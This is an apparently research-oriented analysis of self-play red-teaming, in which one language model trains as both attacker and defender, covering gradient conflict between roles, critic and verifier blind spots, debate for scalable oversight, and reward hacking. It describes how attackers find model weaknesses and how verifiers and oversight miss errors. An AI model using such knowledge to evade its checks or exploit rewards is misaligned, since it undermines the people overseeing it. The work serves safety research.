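The coupling terms cancel, so this is exactly the change we would see with separate weights.

For example, suppose the defender's gradient has length 2, the attacker's has length 1, and the step size is 0.1. The cosine of the angle between the gradients ranges from −1 when they point in opposite directions to +1 when they point in the same direction. If the cosine is −0.6, the dot product is $2 \times 1 \times (-0.6) = -1.2$.

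| | Separate weights | Shared, cosine −0.6 | Shared, cosine +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's gain against a frozen attacker | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Attacker's gain against a frozen defender | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.22 |
| Change in the defender's reward in self-play | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

When the cosine is −0.6, the attacker gets slightly worse at attacking, even though the trainer took a step to improve it. Someone watching only the self-play score would see the defender's reward rise by 0.30 in all three cases.

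This makes self-play curves hard to interpret. When the Self-RedTeam defender's rate of harmless replies settles near 100%, the defender may have become very strong, the attacker may have become weak, or both. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by testing against frozen opponents.

In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues ran this kind of test on a Qwen model with separate role adapters, using the untrained model as the frozen opponent. Attacks succeeded 18.6% of the time when neither role was trained and 10.9% of the time when both were. Those two figures alone don't show whether the attacker learned anything, but the tests against the untrained model show that both roles improved, the defender more than the attacker. The trained attacker succeeded 23.5% of the time against the untrained defender, and the untrained attacker succeeded 8.2% of the time against the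 trained defender.

The algebra also limits how much damage one small shared step can do. If we add the two roles' gains against frozen opponents, we get

$$\eta\,|g_A + g_D|^2,$$

which is never negative. A small step can't make both roles worse at once. At worst, neither role improves, which requires $g_A = -g_D$, as in matching pennies with a single number.

A shared update can make only the role with the shorter gradient worse. In the example, the attacker's gradient is half as long as the defender's, so the attacker gets worse whenever the cosine is below −0.5. If the gradients are equally long, neither role gets worse, and the gain each would make from a separate update is multiplied by (1 + cosine). In the toy game with labels, the cosine at the starting point is $-c$, so this factor is again $1-c$.

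The way Liu and colleagues rescale the scores may therefore help protect the weaker role. For each role, they subtract the average from the adjusted scores and divide by the standard deviation, so both roles' scores have the same spread. This prevents a difference in the scale of the scores from making one role's gradient much longer than the other's, but it doesn't guarantee gradients of equal length, since the roles write different kinds of text.

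### When sharing helps both roles

If the cosine is positive, each role gains more from a shared step than from a separate one. This can happen even in a zero-sum game, because the roles may need the same skill to bring about the opposite outcomes they are rewarded for.

*Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2017) studies games in which an attacker divides its pieces into two sets and a defender destroys one of them. The defender's best strategy is to destroy the set with the higher "potential", a numerical measure of its strength. Constructing the best attacker also requires working out which set has the higher potential. A single neural network could therefore be trained to make this comparison and play both sides. An update that makes the comparison more accurate should improve both the attacker and the defender, so we expect their gradients to agree.

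Some of the agreement between the roles in Self-RedTeam probably comes from outside the contest. Both roles get the formatting bonus, so a step that teaches one role the format is likely to help the other. The main version also includes ordinary questions, which add a third gradient to the sum. That gradient can help or hurt each role, depending on the dot product between it and the role's own gradient.

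In red-teaming, we might expect some shared updates to help both roles and others to help one but hurt the other. Better knowledge of what makes a request harmful is useful for both attack and defence. A general tendency to refuse helps the defender with harmful prompts but makes the attacker less willing to write them. The cosine combines all such effects into one number, so a value near zero could mean that the roles have little effect on each other or that large positive and negative effects cancel.

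### Which parts of the argument hold up

La Malfa and colleagues define $J_A$ and $J_D$ as functions of the same shared weights, with $J_A = -J_D$. The full gradients therefore sum to zero, so the paper's formula for the summed update is correct only for role-wise gradients.

The choice of gradient also matters for the step the paper takes for the defender alone. The paper says that if the gradients are aligned, improving the defender also raises the attacker's reward. But full gradients can't be aligned in a zero-sum game, because $\nabla J_A \cdot \nabla J_D = -|\nabla J_D|^2$, which is never positive.

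With role-wise gradients, the dot product shows how a step for the defender changes the attacker's performance against a *frozen* defender. In the example with a cosine of −0.6, the defender's half of the update lowers the attacker's performance by 0.12 and the attacker's own half raises it by 0.10, for a net loss of 0.02. The gradients can also be aligned in this sense, in which case sharing makes both roles stronger. La Malfa and colleagues describe alignment as a route to self-consistency, yet they write in their summary that improving the defender can weaken the attacker, which requires the gradients to conflict.

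The attacker's reward in self-play can fall because the attacker gets weaker or because the defender gets stronger. Even with separate weights, a step for the defender reduces that reward by about $\eta|g_D|^2$. This is the purpose of training the defender, and it doesn't make the attacker less skilled. Separate adapters only prevent the additional change that shared weights would cause in the attacker's own ability, which is $\eta\,g_A\cdot g_D$.

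The same problem affects the analysis of successful and unsuccessful attacks. A separate attacker would also become less likely to repeat prompts that fail and more likely to repeat those that work, and a separate defender would also learn to fix the weakness. These are ordinary effects of reinforcement learning, and they are why we expect adversarial training to work.

Sharing adds an interaction between the two changes. In a single round, the dot product of the roles' gradients is

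$$-r^2\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_D \mid y_A)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_A).$$

Since $r^2$ is positive whether $r$ is 1 or −1, successful and failed attacks produce the same kind of interaction between the roles. If a change that makes the reply more likely also tends to make the prompt more likely, the roles conflict in both cases. After a failed attack, for example, reinforcing the safe reply would also reinforce the prompt that failed. So the more similarly the network treats prompts and replies, the more the roles should interfere with each other within a round. The dot product for a whole batch also depends on how prompts in some rounds interact with replies in others.

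La Malfa and colleagues' case for resisted attacks also applies less widely than it seems. In their game, a refusal earns 0, so it doesn't push the weights in either direction. In their equilibrium analysis, they also assume that the defender can earn at most 0 on a malicious prompt, which rules out $r > 0$ for those prompts. That case does occur in Self-RedTeam, which gives a positive score for refusing them.

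Even there, a failed attack alone doesn't determine which prompts the attacker tries next. The probabilities of all possible prompts must add up to one, so the attacker can only make a prompt less likely by making others more likely. If every prompt earned the same reward, the updates would cancel on average. An attacker facing a defender that resists every prompt equally well would have nothing to learn from, whether or not the two share weights. This, rather than conflicting gradients, could be why a contest stalls late in training.

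The claim that both roles end up compromised is plausible if it means each role is weaker than it would have been with separate weights. But a small shared step can't make both roles worse than they were before it. The weights would stop changing while both roles still had something to gain from the contest only if their gradients were equal in length and opposite in direction (a cosine of −1). *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa et al.) reports cosines that are negative but much closer to 0 than to −1.

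La Malfa and colleagues are right that sharing weights can weaken the attacker and that separate adapters would prevent this. But they don't show that the effect is large, or that a shared network must settle into self-consistency.

### Larger steps

All of these results assume small steps. Liu and colleagues partly guard against large ones in Self-RedTeam's training. Their loss gives no further credit for changing the probability of a piece of text beyond a set limit, and they penalise the network for moving away from its original behaviour. But training takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way, so we can't predict from one calculation how the roles will differ at the end.

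When steps are large, players can interfere with each other even if they share no weights. Kuba and colleagues give an example of two cooperating agents with separate weights, whose reward is the product of their actions. Each agent draws its action from a bell curve whose average it can adjust. The averages start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the average reward is −0.0625. If one agent stays fixed, the other can raise the reward by moving its average towards the fixed agent's sign. But if both make the largest move the example allows, a shift of 1, the averages become 0.75 and −0.75. The average reward then falls to −0.5625, although either agent's move would have raised it on its own.

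Their solution is to update the agents one at a time, with each agent accounting for the changes earlier agents have made. In the example, if one agent has already moved to 0.75, the other should move up to 1.25, which gives an average reward of about 0.94. Training the attacker and the defender in turn would similarly let each role respond to the other's latest version. But taking turns wouldn't remove update coupling from a shared network, because a step for the defender alone would still change the attacker's performance against a frozen defender by about $\eta\,g_A\cdot g_D$.

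## The argument from shared representations

Separate adapters remove update coupling, but the critic may still miss every fault that depends on a distinction the base network never learned, no matter how much reward it could earn by finding one. This argument is strongest when the critic also decides the reward. With an outside judge, the critic can find such faults by luck. Also, the network's features do represent many of the faults that a critic misses.

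### The argument step by step

Suppose a network answers questions about which medicines are safe to take with alcohol. It has never learned to tell two of these medicines apart and calls both safe, although only the first is. A critic with the same weights would gain reward by objecting to the second answer and lose reward by objecting to the first. But its features are the same for both answers, so it is equally likely to object to either.

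The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To exploit a weakness on purpose, a role must pick it out, which means behaving differently where the weakness is present.
2. A role can pick out a weakness only if some internal feature marks it.
3. Roles that share weights read the same features.
4. So if no feature marks a weakness, neither role can exploit it on purpose.

The first two premises apply to any network. The third rules out the critic having a feature the generator lacks, which might happen if the two were trained as separate networks. But the two roles don't necessarily use the same features, because each role's instructions are part of its input and affect which features are active.

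The argument also applies more naturally to gaps in knowledge than to most of the weaknesses that red-teaming looks for. A weakness is missing from the features only if the network treats two cases alike when they call for different responses, as with the two medicines. If a defender refuses a plain request but complies with a reworded version, its features already differ between the two, and an attacker with the same weights could learn to use that difference.

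The two medicines have different names, so the network could in principle memorise which one is dangerous. It is more likely to lack a feature that groups dangerous medicines together. Without one, each role would have to learn about each dangerous medicine separately.

### Not represented, not used, or never tried

A critic can fail to report a fault for reasons that have nothing to do with missing features.

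| | What is missing | In the medicine example | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not represented | A feature that marks the fault | Nothing in the network separates dangerous medicines from safe ones | New training data, a reference source, or a critic with different features |
| Represented but not used by this role | A link from the feature to what the role writes | The network encodes which medicines react with alcohol, but the critic's verdicts ignore it | Different instructions, or more training in that role |
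| Never tried | An attempt that exposes the fault | No question about the second medicine ever came up | More attempts, or more varied ones |

Only the first case supports the argument, but all three look the same in a training log because the critic's output omits the fault in each case.

Models often seem to represent knowledge they don't use. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the true answer if it was missing. They measured how often different scoring methods ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. Some methods used the model's own probabilities, including the probability that it would say "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. The other method was a probe, a simple classifier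 trained to predict correctness from the model's activations.

The probe did better than every method based on the model's probabilities, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every incorrect one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

A critic has roughly the same task as a model asked whether an answer is correct, so these results suggest that a critic with the generator's weights would also leave some of the knowledge in those weights unused. However, the probe learned to use this knowledge from about 2,000 labelled questions, and a critic trained with rewards from an outside judge might learn to use it too.

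We also can't easily tell whether a model is unable to produce the missing answers or just never tried them. If an answer doesn't appear in 1,000 attempts, we can only be fairly confident that its chance per attempt is below about 0.3%. The model might still produce it in a million attempts.

Changing a model's role is sometimes enough to make it use knowledge it had left unused. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests whether models correct an error in their own output and the same error when someone else presents it. They often corrected only the second, and this "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The models therefore had the knowledge to correct many of these errors.

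A critic reads the generator's answer as someone else's text, so it may catch errors that the generator would have left alone. But *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tests models on questions about medical images, reports that models accept their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even when they aren't told who wrote them.

### When the critic decides the reward

Suppose there is no outside judge and the critic's verdict sets the generator's reward. If the critic can't tell the two medicines apart, it will treat a false reassurance about the unsafe medicine the same as a true reassurance about the safe one. The generator might happen to write a correct warning, but it would get the same reward for a needless warning about the safe medicine. More attempts don't help, because the reward never indicates which warning was right.

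*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) describes a training loop with this problem. A small "student" model answers questions, a verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and the student trains on corrected versions of the rejected ones. If $q$ is the share of answers that are wrong and $\beta$ is the share of those wrong answers that the verifier accepts, then a fraction $q\beta$ of all answers are wrong but accepted. For example, if $q$ is 40% and $\beta$ is 25%, the student can learn from errors in 30% of its answers, but the loop treats another 10% as correct when they are wrong.

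Rajput and colleagues ran this loop on grade-school maths problems, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. They hid the correct answers from the verifier and used them only to measure the true error rate. By the verifier's verdicts, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong throughout training, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. Training had made the student worse, and the verifier's error rate did not show this. This was a single training run, but the gap between the two error rates is large.

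They also found that a fixed verifier missed more of the errors made by stronger students. $\beta$ rose from 12% for a student with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion, presumably because stronger students make subtler mistakes. The students and the verifier were separate models from different companies, so a verifier can have large blind spots without sharing weights with the model it checks. Sharing weights guarantees that any distinction missing from the generator's features is also missing from the critic's.

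A critic with the same weights can still have information that the generator lacked. *VeriHarness* (2026), a paper on checking long tasks with the same model that performed them, gives three reasons for this. The critic can compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree. It can focus on one claim at a time, and it can look up a source or redo a calculation to test that claim.

In the medicine example, a critic doesn't need to have learned which medicines react with alcohol if it can read this in the package leaflet. Premise 2 is therefore too narrow, since the mark that identifies a weakness can come from text the critic gathers while checking. But the critic must first decide to check the claim. *VeriHarness* warns that shared blind spots can persist when a claim goes unexamined or when the available evidence can't settle it.

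*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) argues the opposite, that sharing weights makes exploitation harder. It trains an Actor that turns a description into a formal planning problem, a Judge that scores the result and an Editor that repairs it. The Actor could learn to earn high scores for incorrect output. If the networks were separate, it could change in many ways that the Judge's and Editor's training would never counteract. If the three roles share most of their weights, most changes to the Actor also affect the other two, so only the small set of weights that the Actor alone uses can change without being counteracted.

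This result holds only for small changes, and only if the Judge's and Editor's objectives respond to changes in the shared weights. The two objectives would not counteract an error that affects neither of them. The Judge also learns from the results of a separate program that tries to solve each planning problem, so the system doesn't rely entirely on what the network can recognise.

### When an outside judge decides the reward

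With an outside judge, as in Self-RedTeam, the attacker can be rewarded for a prompt that happens to exploit a weakness, even if it doesn't understand that weakness. The judge only has to score the prompt correctly.

If each attempt has a probability $p$ of hitting the weakness, the chance of at least one hit in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of a hit, 100,000 attempts give about a 9.5% chance of at least one hit, and ten million give a 99.995% chance. Self-RedTeam's attacker has about 13,000 seeds to rewrite, so one attempt on each would give a 1.3% chance.

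Real attempts aren't independent, because training changes what the attacker tries. If the attacker settles on a few successful tactics, its chance of hitting an unrelated weakness could fall far below one in a million. Varied attacks therefore matter for weaknesses that the network doesn't represent, since the attacker can find those only by luck.

After a single hit, the trainer makes the successful prompt more likely, and if the attacker repeats it, the defender gets more chances to learn a better response. But turning one hit into a general skill requires features that the prompt shares with similar cases.

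We can see this by letting a critic make lucky objections in the medicine example. Suppose its tendency to object is the sum of the weights on the active features. Every question activates a general "medicine" feature and a feature for that medicine's name. The critic objects to an answer about one dangerous medicine, the outside judge rewards the critic, and the trainer raises the weight on each active feature by 1. The table shows how much the critic's tendency to object rises, with and without an extra feature for medicines that react with alcohol.

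| Next question | No marking feature | With a marking feature |
|---|---|---|
| The same medicine | +2 | +3 |
| Another dangerous medicine | +1 | +2 |
| A safe medicine | +1 | +1 |

Without the feature marking which medicines are dangerous, what the critic learns about one medicine makes it more suspicious of dangerous and safe medicines alike. The judge will then penalise it for objecting to safe ones, which undoes the general increase in suspicion and leaves little except what the critic learned about one name. With the feature, the critic also becomes more suspicious of other dangerous medicines.

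The example keeps the features fixed, but ordinary training changes them too. Lucky hits on many different dangerous medicines could teach the network a new feature that groups them together. The network could therefore come to represent a weakness that it doesn't represent today. In a shared network, the generator could also use the new feature, so sharing would help spread it. With separate adapters on a frozen base, each role would have to learn the feature in its own adapter.

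The outside classifier that judges replies can also miss harmful ones. If it does, the attacker gets no reward for a successful attack, just as it would get none if the critic were the judge and missed the harm.

### Young's theorem on debate

*Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) turns the idea of shared features into a theorem about how much two models' best joint answer could improve on the best answer either could reach alone. The paper compares debate between two models with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a single model learns to satisfy written principles by critiquing its own answers.

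Young treats each possible answer $y$ as a vector $h(y)$, a list of numbers that describes it. Model A can represent answers in a subspace $V_A$, a flat region through the origin such as a line or a plane, and model B has a subspace $V_B$ of the same dimension. The principles favour one direction $w$ of length 1, and the score of an answer is $w \cdot h(y)$.

Among answers of length 1, A's best score is the length of the projection of $w$ onto $V_A$. This is 1 if $w$ lies in $V_A$ and 0 if $w$ is orthogonal to $V_A$.

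Principal angles measure how far apart the two subspaces are. The first angle, $\theta_1$, is between the two closest directions, $u_1$ in $V_A$ and $v_1$ in $V_B$. The second is between the next closest pair, $u_2$ and $v_2$, where $u_2$ is at right angles to $u_1$ and $v_2$ to $v_1$, and so on. The subspaces are identical if all the angles are 0° and orthogonal if all are 90°.

Whenever $\theta_i$ is above zero, part of $v_i$ lies outside $V_A$. Rescaled to length 1, this part is

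$$\tilde v_i = \frac{v_i - \cos\theta_i\,u_i}{\sin\theta_i}.$$

These are the directions that B can add to A's. The private information $\eta$ measures how much they matter for the score:

$$\eta = \sqrt{\sum_{i:\,\theta_i>0} (w\cdot\tilde v_i)^2}.$$

(This $\eta$ is unrelated to the step size in the earlier gradient calculations.) B may have a lot of information that A lacks, but $\eta = 0$ if none of it affects the score.

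Let A be the model with the higher best score, and call that score $K$. B's private directions are at right angles to everything in $V_A$, so Pythagoras' theorem gives a best combined score of $\sqrt{K^2+\eta^2}$. The debate advantage $\Delta$ is the improvement over A alone:

$$\Delta = \sqrt{K^2+\eta^2}-K.$$

For $K = 0.8$, this gives:

| Private information $\eta$ | Best combined score | Debate advantage $\Delta$ |
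|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.806 | 0.006 |
| 0.6 | 1.000 | 0.200 |

The last row shows the largest advantage possible when $K = 0.8$, because no answer can score above 1. It has six times as much private information as the row above and about 32 times the advantage. When $\eta$ is small compared with $K$, the advantage is roughly $\eta^2/2K$, so a little private information gives very little advantage. When $\eta$ is much larger than $K$, the advantage is close to $\eta$. Young calls this change a phase transition, although the advantage shifts smoothly from one pattern to the other.

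Young also shows that $\eta = K\tan(\theta/2)$ when all the principal angles equal $\theta$ and both models capture $w$ equally well. Models whose subspaces are 10° apart could improve on the better score by only about 0.4%, and models at right angles by about 41%. At 90°, $\eta$ equals $K$ because $\tan 45° = 1$, so Young is mistaken in writing that the advantage grows without bound as the angles approach 90°.

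### What follows for roles that share weights

If $V_A = V_B$, all the principal angles are zero. Neither model has any private information, so $\eta = 0$ and $\Delta = 0$. Under the theorem's assumptions, the best answer debate can reach is then no better than the best RLAIF can reach with one model.

Young applies this corollary to debaters that share weights and concludes that sharing weights removes the reason to hold a debate. Irving and colleagues had considered shared weights convenient because they make the two debaters equally capable.

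Young also says the corollary covers models trained on the same data, but the proof requires identical subspaces. Young acknowledges elsewhere that randomness in training can produce different subspaces from the same data.

Roles with separate adapters are probably more independent than roles that share one network, but less independent than two unrelated networks. Young expects models fine-tuned from the same base to differ in only a few directions. If so, separate adapters would give the critic little private information in most subjects, but could give it more in a subject that only the critic's training covered.

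### When competition stops two models from combining what they know

Models with different knowledge may still fail to combine it if the reward for competing is too high. Young shows this with a game in which each debater either shares its best information or argues strategically for its own side. The answer scores $R$ if both share, $P$ if both argue strategically and $S$ if only one shares, with $R > P > S$. Each debater's payoff is the score of the answer, plus a bonus $\lambda$ if that debater argued strategically.

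Model A moves first. If it argues strategically, B will do the same, since $P + \lambda$ is more than $S$. If A shares, B will also share as long as $R$ is more than $S + \lambda$. A therefore expects $R$ from sharing and $P + \lambda$ from arguing strategically, and it shares only if

$$\lambda < R - P.$$

For example, let $R = 1$, $P = 0.7$ and $S = 0.2$, so the threshold is 0.3. With a bonus of 0.5, B would still share if A did, because 1 is more than 0.7. But A can get 1.2 by arguing strategically, so both argue strategically and the answer scores only 0.7.

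This game is not zero-sum, because both debaters benefit from a better answer. We can make it zero-sum by giving each debater its original payoff minus its opponent's. The answer's score then cancels, and only the difference in bonuses remains. Any bonus above zero now makes both argue strategically, so the threshold falls from $R - P$ to 0.

The result matters for answers that need a contribution from both sides. A critic in a zero-sum contest still has a reason to reveal a fault, because doing so usually wins. If two roles have the same subspace, they have nothing to combine, whatever the reward. Strict competition is a greater obstacle for two networks that each hold part of an answer.

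### Testing the theorem's assumptions

The formula for $\Delta$ assumes that debate can reach every answer in the combined subspace $V_A + V_B$. Young justifies this by saying that debate can reach any answer that *either* model can represent. But the combined subspace also includes mixtures that neither model can represent alone. If debate could only produce A's best answer or B's best answer, its best score would be the higher of those two answers' scores, and the advantage would always be zero.

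In one of Young's examples, debater A's knowledge spans $e_1$ and $e_2$, debater B's spans $e_1$ and $e_3$, and the ideal answer lies halfway between $e_2$ and $e_3$. Each debater can score at most 0.71 alone, while the ideal answer scores 1. Neither debater can write that answer, so the judge or the rules of the debate must combine their contributions. A critic that only points out faults may not contribute enough to make this possible. The corollary for identical subspaces avoids this problem because combining a subspace with itself adds nothing.

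The formula also depends on linear scoring. Real principles often impose several conditions at once, such as being both helpful and harmless, and a single direction can't capture them well. Young accepts this limitation and suggests that the linear model works best for small changes around a particular answer. The corollary doesn't depend on linear scoring, because two models that can reach exactly the same answers have equal best scores under any scoring rule.

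Linear subspaces may also poorly describe the information that one model represents and another doesn't. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) separates models' representations into a shared part and a private part. Linear classifiers could extract much more from the shared part than from a private part of the same size, but the two parts were related nonlinearly. An estimate of $\eta$ based on linear directions could therefore miss some of the private information.

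More importantly for a network with two roles, shared weights don't guarantee that both roles use the same subspaces. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) measures the principal angles between the subspaces that a single Llama model uses for the same variable in different tasks. The overlap varied from layer to layer, and for the variable that held the answer, it rose well above chance around layers 16 to 20. Instructions to generate or to criticise could likewise lead one network to use partly different features. Young's corollary would still apply to everything the network *can* represent, but not necessarily to what each role uses.

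Another limitation is that $\Delta$ compares the best scores each method could achieve, not the scores that training actually produces. Suppose a generator could score 0.8 with its present features but currently scores 0.5. A critic with the same features might help it reach 0.8. Young's debate advantage would still be zero, because an ideal RLAIF process could have reached 0.8 too. The theorem doesn't establish which method would reach that score in practice.

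The methods may also differ in how often they lead to reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes experimental results on debate as mixed, but cites recent evidence that training with debate leads to less reward hacking than a standard RLAIF baseline. Both methods could still have the same best possible score.

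Finally, Young doesn't model a critic that draws out knowledge the generator has but fails to use. The theorem assumes that each model gets the best score its subspace allows, which leaves no unused knowledge to draw out. Young also assumes that the judge scores every answer perfectly, so a critic can't help by pointing out errors the judge would otherwise miss.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied a setting where the judge does need help in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). A proposer wrote and defended a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They list only one debater model for each of their five debater-judge pairings, so the proposer and critic apparently shared weights. For comparison, the judge also assessed solutions after hearing only from the proposer.

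Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings. Scores rose by 14.0 points for both Qwen3.5-122B and Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 15.7 for Claude Opus 4.6, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Scores did not change significantly in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge often repeated the critic's claims without checking them.

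A critic can therefore be useful even if it comes from the same model as the proposer. When it correctly rejected a solution, it used information that the proposer either lacked or didn't act on while writing and defending that solution. Elasky and colleagues didn't train any of the models in these tests, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. We also can't tell from the results how many errors the critic missed because the model had no feature that marked them.

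## How strongly the two roles' updates conflict in experiments

Giving each role its own adapter prevents update coupling, but this only matters if the coupling does significant harm. In the most direct measurement so far, the attacker's and defender's gradients did conflict, but the conflict reduced each update by only about 1%. Attackers with their own adapters have also clearly outperformed Self-RedTeam's shared-weight attackers, but that comparison changed several things besides weight sharing, as did two comparisons that used fully separate models.

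### Measuring the angle between the gradients

In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues measured the cosine between the two roles' gradients in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The team includes people from both sides of the argument over Self-RedTeam. Mickel Liu and Natasha Jaques helped create it, and four others co-wrote the critique of it in *The Attacker in the Mirror*.

They used about 500 conversations, half with harmful goals and half with harmless ones. For each conversation, they computed the two role-wise gradients with the trainer's own rewards and took the cosine between them. They repeated this in three settings:

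1. The untrained model plays both roles, and the gradients are for its own weights.
2. Trained role adapters play the two roles, but the gradients are still for the weights of the base model. These are the updates that a shared network would have received from the same conversations.
3. Trained role adapters play the two roles, and the gradients are for the adapters' weights.

| Setting | Average cosine, harmful goals | Average cosine, harmless goals | Conversations with a negative cosine |
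|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, shared weights | −0.00998 | −0.00663 | 66% |
| Trained adapters, gradients for the base | −0.00505 | −0.00738 | 65% |
| Trained adapters, gradients for the adapters | −0.00012 | −0.00005 | 53% |

The two roles' gradients conflict in both settings where they are for the same weights. The third setting shows no clear conflict, and a conflict there wouldn't matter because updating one adapter can't change the other.

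### How large the conflict is

The cosine between two unrelated gradients is rarely exactly zero. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The base model's gradients have 1.28 billion coordinates, but most of their length lies in far fewer of them. La Malfa and colleagues put the standard deviation for unrelated gradients at 0.0032, which corresponds to about 100,000 dimensions.

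The average cosine for harmful goals is about three times that size. It is also much more precise than any single cosine because it averages over 250 conversations. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0127 to −0.0073, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the negative average, although about a third of individual conversations had a positive cosine.

The effect is still small. The squared length of the summed update is

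$$|g_A+g_D|^2 = |g_A|^2+|g_D|^2+2\,g_A\cdot g_D.$$

If the two gradients have equal length and a cosine of −0.01, the last term reduces the sum of the first two by 1%. La Malfa and colleagues report an average reduction of 0.9%.

If the two roles' gradients are equally long, a shared step gives each role (1 + cosine) times the gain it would have made with separate weights, or 99%. The attacker would get worse from a shared step only if its gradient were less than 1% as long as the defender's.

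### Why the gradients conflict

La Malfa and colleagues also removed the rewards and computed the gradients that would make each role's text more likely. The cosine between the two roles' gradients was then +0.059. They conclude that the conflict comes from the opposing rewards, not from similarity between the roles' representations.

But the conflict requires both opposite rewards and a nonzero cosine. By the earlier formula for a single round, exactly opposite rewards reverse the sign of this cosine without changing its size, so a cosine of zero would stay at zero.

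The measurements fit this formula well. When La Malfa and colleagues rewarded the roles only for the final verdict on each conversation, the cosine was −0.057, nearly the negative of +0.059. The much smaller figure of −0.010 comes from the rewards they used in training, which also score each turn. Scoring each turn gives different parts of the text different credit, which makes the two roles' updates less closely related.

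Self-RedTeam has only one reply per round and gives each role one score for it, so the cosine of −0.057 is probably the better estimate of the conflict between its two roles' updates. Each role would then keep about 94% of its gain.

On harmless prompts, the attacker gets −1 whether the defender answers helpfully or refuses unnecessarily, so the two roles aren't really competing over the outcome. Some of the conflict measured on these prompts may therefore come from this particular reward design.

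### From one conversation to a whole batch

These cosines compare the two roles' gradients within one conversation, but a trainer averages over many conversations before it changes the weights.

A batch of $n$ conversations has $n$ matched pairs of gradients, where both come from the same conversation, and $n(n-1)$ mismatched pairs. If all the gradients have the same length, the dot product of the two averages is proportional to

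$$\frac{c+(n-1)m}{n},$$

where $c$ is the average cosine of matched pairs and $m$ is the average cosine of mismatched pairs.

As a control, La Malfa and colleagues measured $m$ for harmful goals and got +0.00095. They use this to show that the conflict is specific to each conversation and isn't a fixed direction in which the model always moves. It also means the conflict may disappear in a large batch. With $c = -0.00998$ and $m = 0.00095$, the two kinds of pair cancel in a batch of about 12 conversations. In a batch of 100, the dot product would be slightly positive, so sharing weights would help both roles a little.

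This doesn't show that sharing helps, because the paper gives no margin of error for $m$, and a value that small could easily have the wrong sign. If $m$ were really −0.001, the cosine for a batch of 100 could be as low as about −0.11. Training batches also include several conversations from each seed, and these may interact differently from conversations with unrelated goals. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure the cosine between the two averaged gradients in real training batches.

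### Whether a small conflict could explain a collapse

A loss of 1% per step can't by itself produce the collapse that La Malfa and colleagues predict in *The Attacker in the Mirror*. If separate training would have improved a role by 10 percentage points, shared training would improve it by about 9.9. Over 65 steps, the length of the main Qwen run, a shared model could make up the difference with less than one extra step. At a cosine of −0.057, four extra steps would be enough.

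The loss could add up to more if the conflict grew during training, but there is little sign of this so far. For harmful goals, the cosine for the trained adapters was about half that for the untrained model, and for harmless goals it was only slightly more negative. These adapters were trained separately, though. Training with shared weights could make the roles conflict more, and the measurements don't include a shared training run.

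The two roles could also conflict severely over one behaviour even if their average conflict is small. Suppose that 1% of each gradient's squared length comes from components that affect how readily the network refuses, that the two roles' gradients are exactly opposite in those components, and that the rest of the two gradients is unrelated. The overall cosine would be only −0.01, but shared updates would leave the network's tendency to refuse unchanged. The measured cosine varied from −0.034 in one group of weights to −0.0024 in another, though we don't know which behaviours those weights affect.

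The measurement is therefore strong evidence against a general collapse at the start of training. It does not show whether the roles get stuck on particular behaviours, or whether their conflict grows over a long shared run.

### Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play

La Malfa and colleagues designed Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, with its separate role adapters, to keep most of the savings of a shared network. If $W$ is one of the frozen base model's weight matrices, the two roles use

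$$W + B_A C_A \quad\text{and}\quad W + B_D C_D.$$

Each product is a matrix of the same size as $W$, built from two much thinner matrices whose shared dimension is called the rank. For example, a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million weights, but a rank-16 adapter for it has only about 66,000. Across a whole model, each adapter increases the parameter count by 0.9% to 3.3%.

The rest of the set-up follows Self-RedTeam closely. La Malfa and colleagues adapted its code, kept its instructions for both roles, drew seeds from the same dataset and used the same classifier as judge. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters for 100 to 200 steps.

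Theorem F.2 in *Reflections and Fragments* states what this separation guarantees. Its first part concerns a single step for the defender while the attacker stays fixed. Suppose the defender's gradient $g_D$ can't change too abruptly, with a constant $L$ limiting how fast it changes as the weights move. A step of size $\eta$ then raises the defender's average reward by at least

$$\eta\left(1-\frac{L\eta}{2}\right)|g_D|^2.$$

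This is positive whenever $\eta$ is below $2/L$. For example, with $L = 4$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the defender gets at least 80% of the gain that a linear estimate predicts.

The second part is that when both roles update at once, the attacker's gradient contributes nothing to the change in the defender's adapter. This follows directly from the design.

Only the second part depends on separate adapters. The first would also hold for a shared network if we tested the updated defender against a frozen copy of the attacker.

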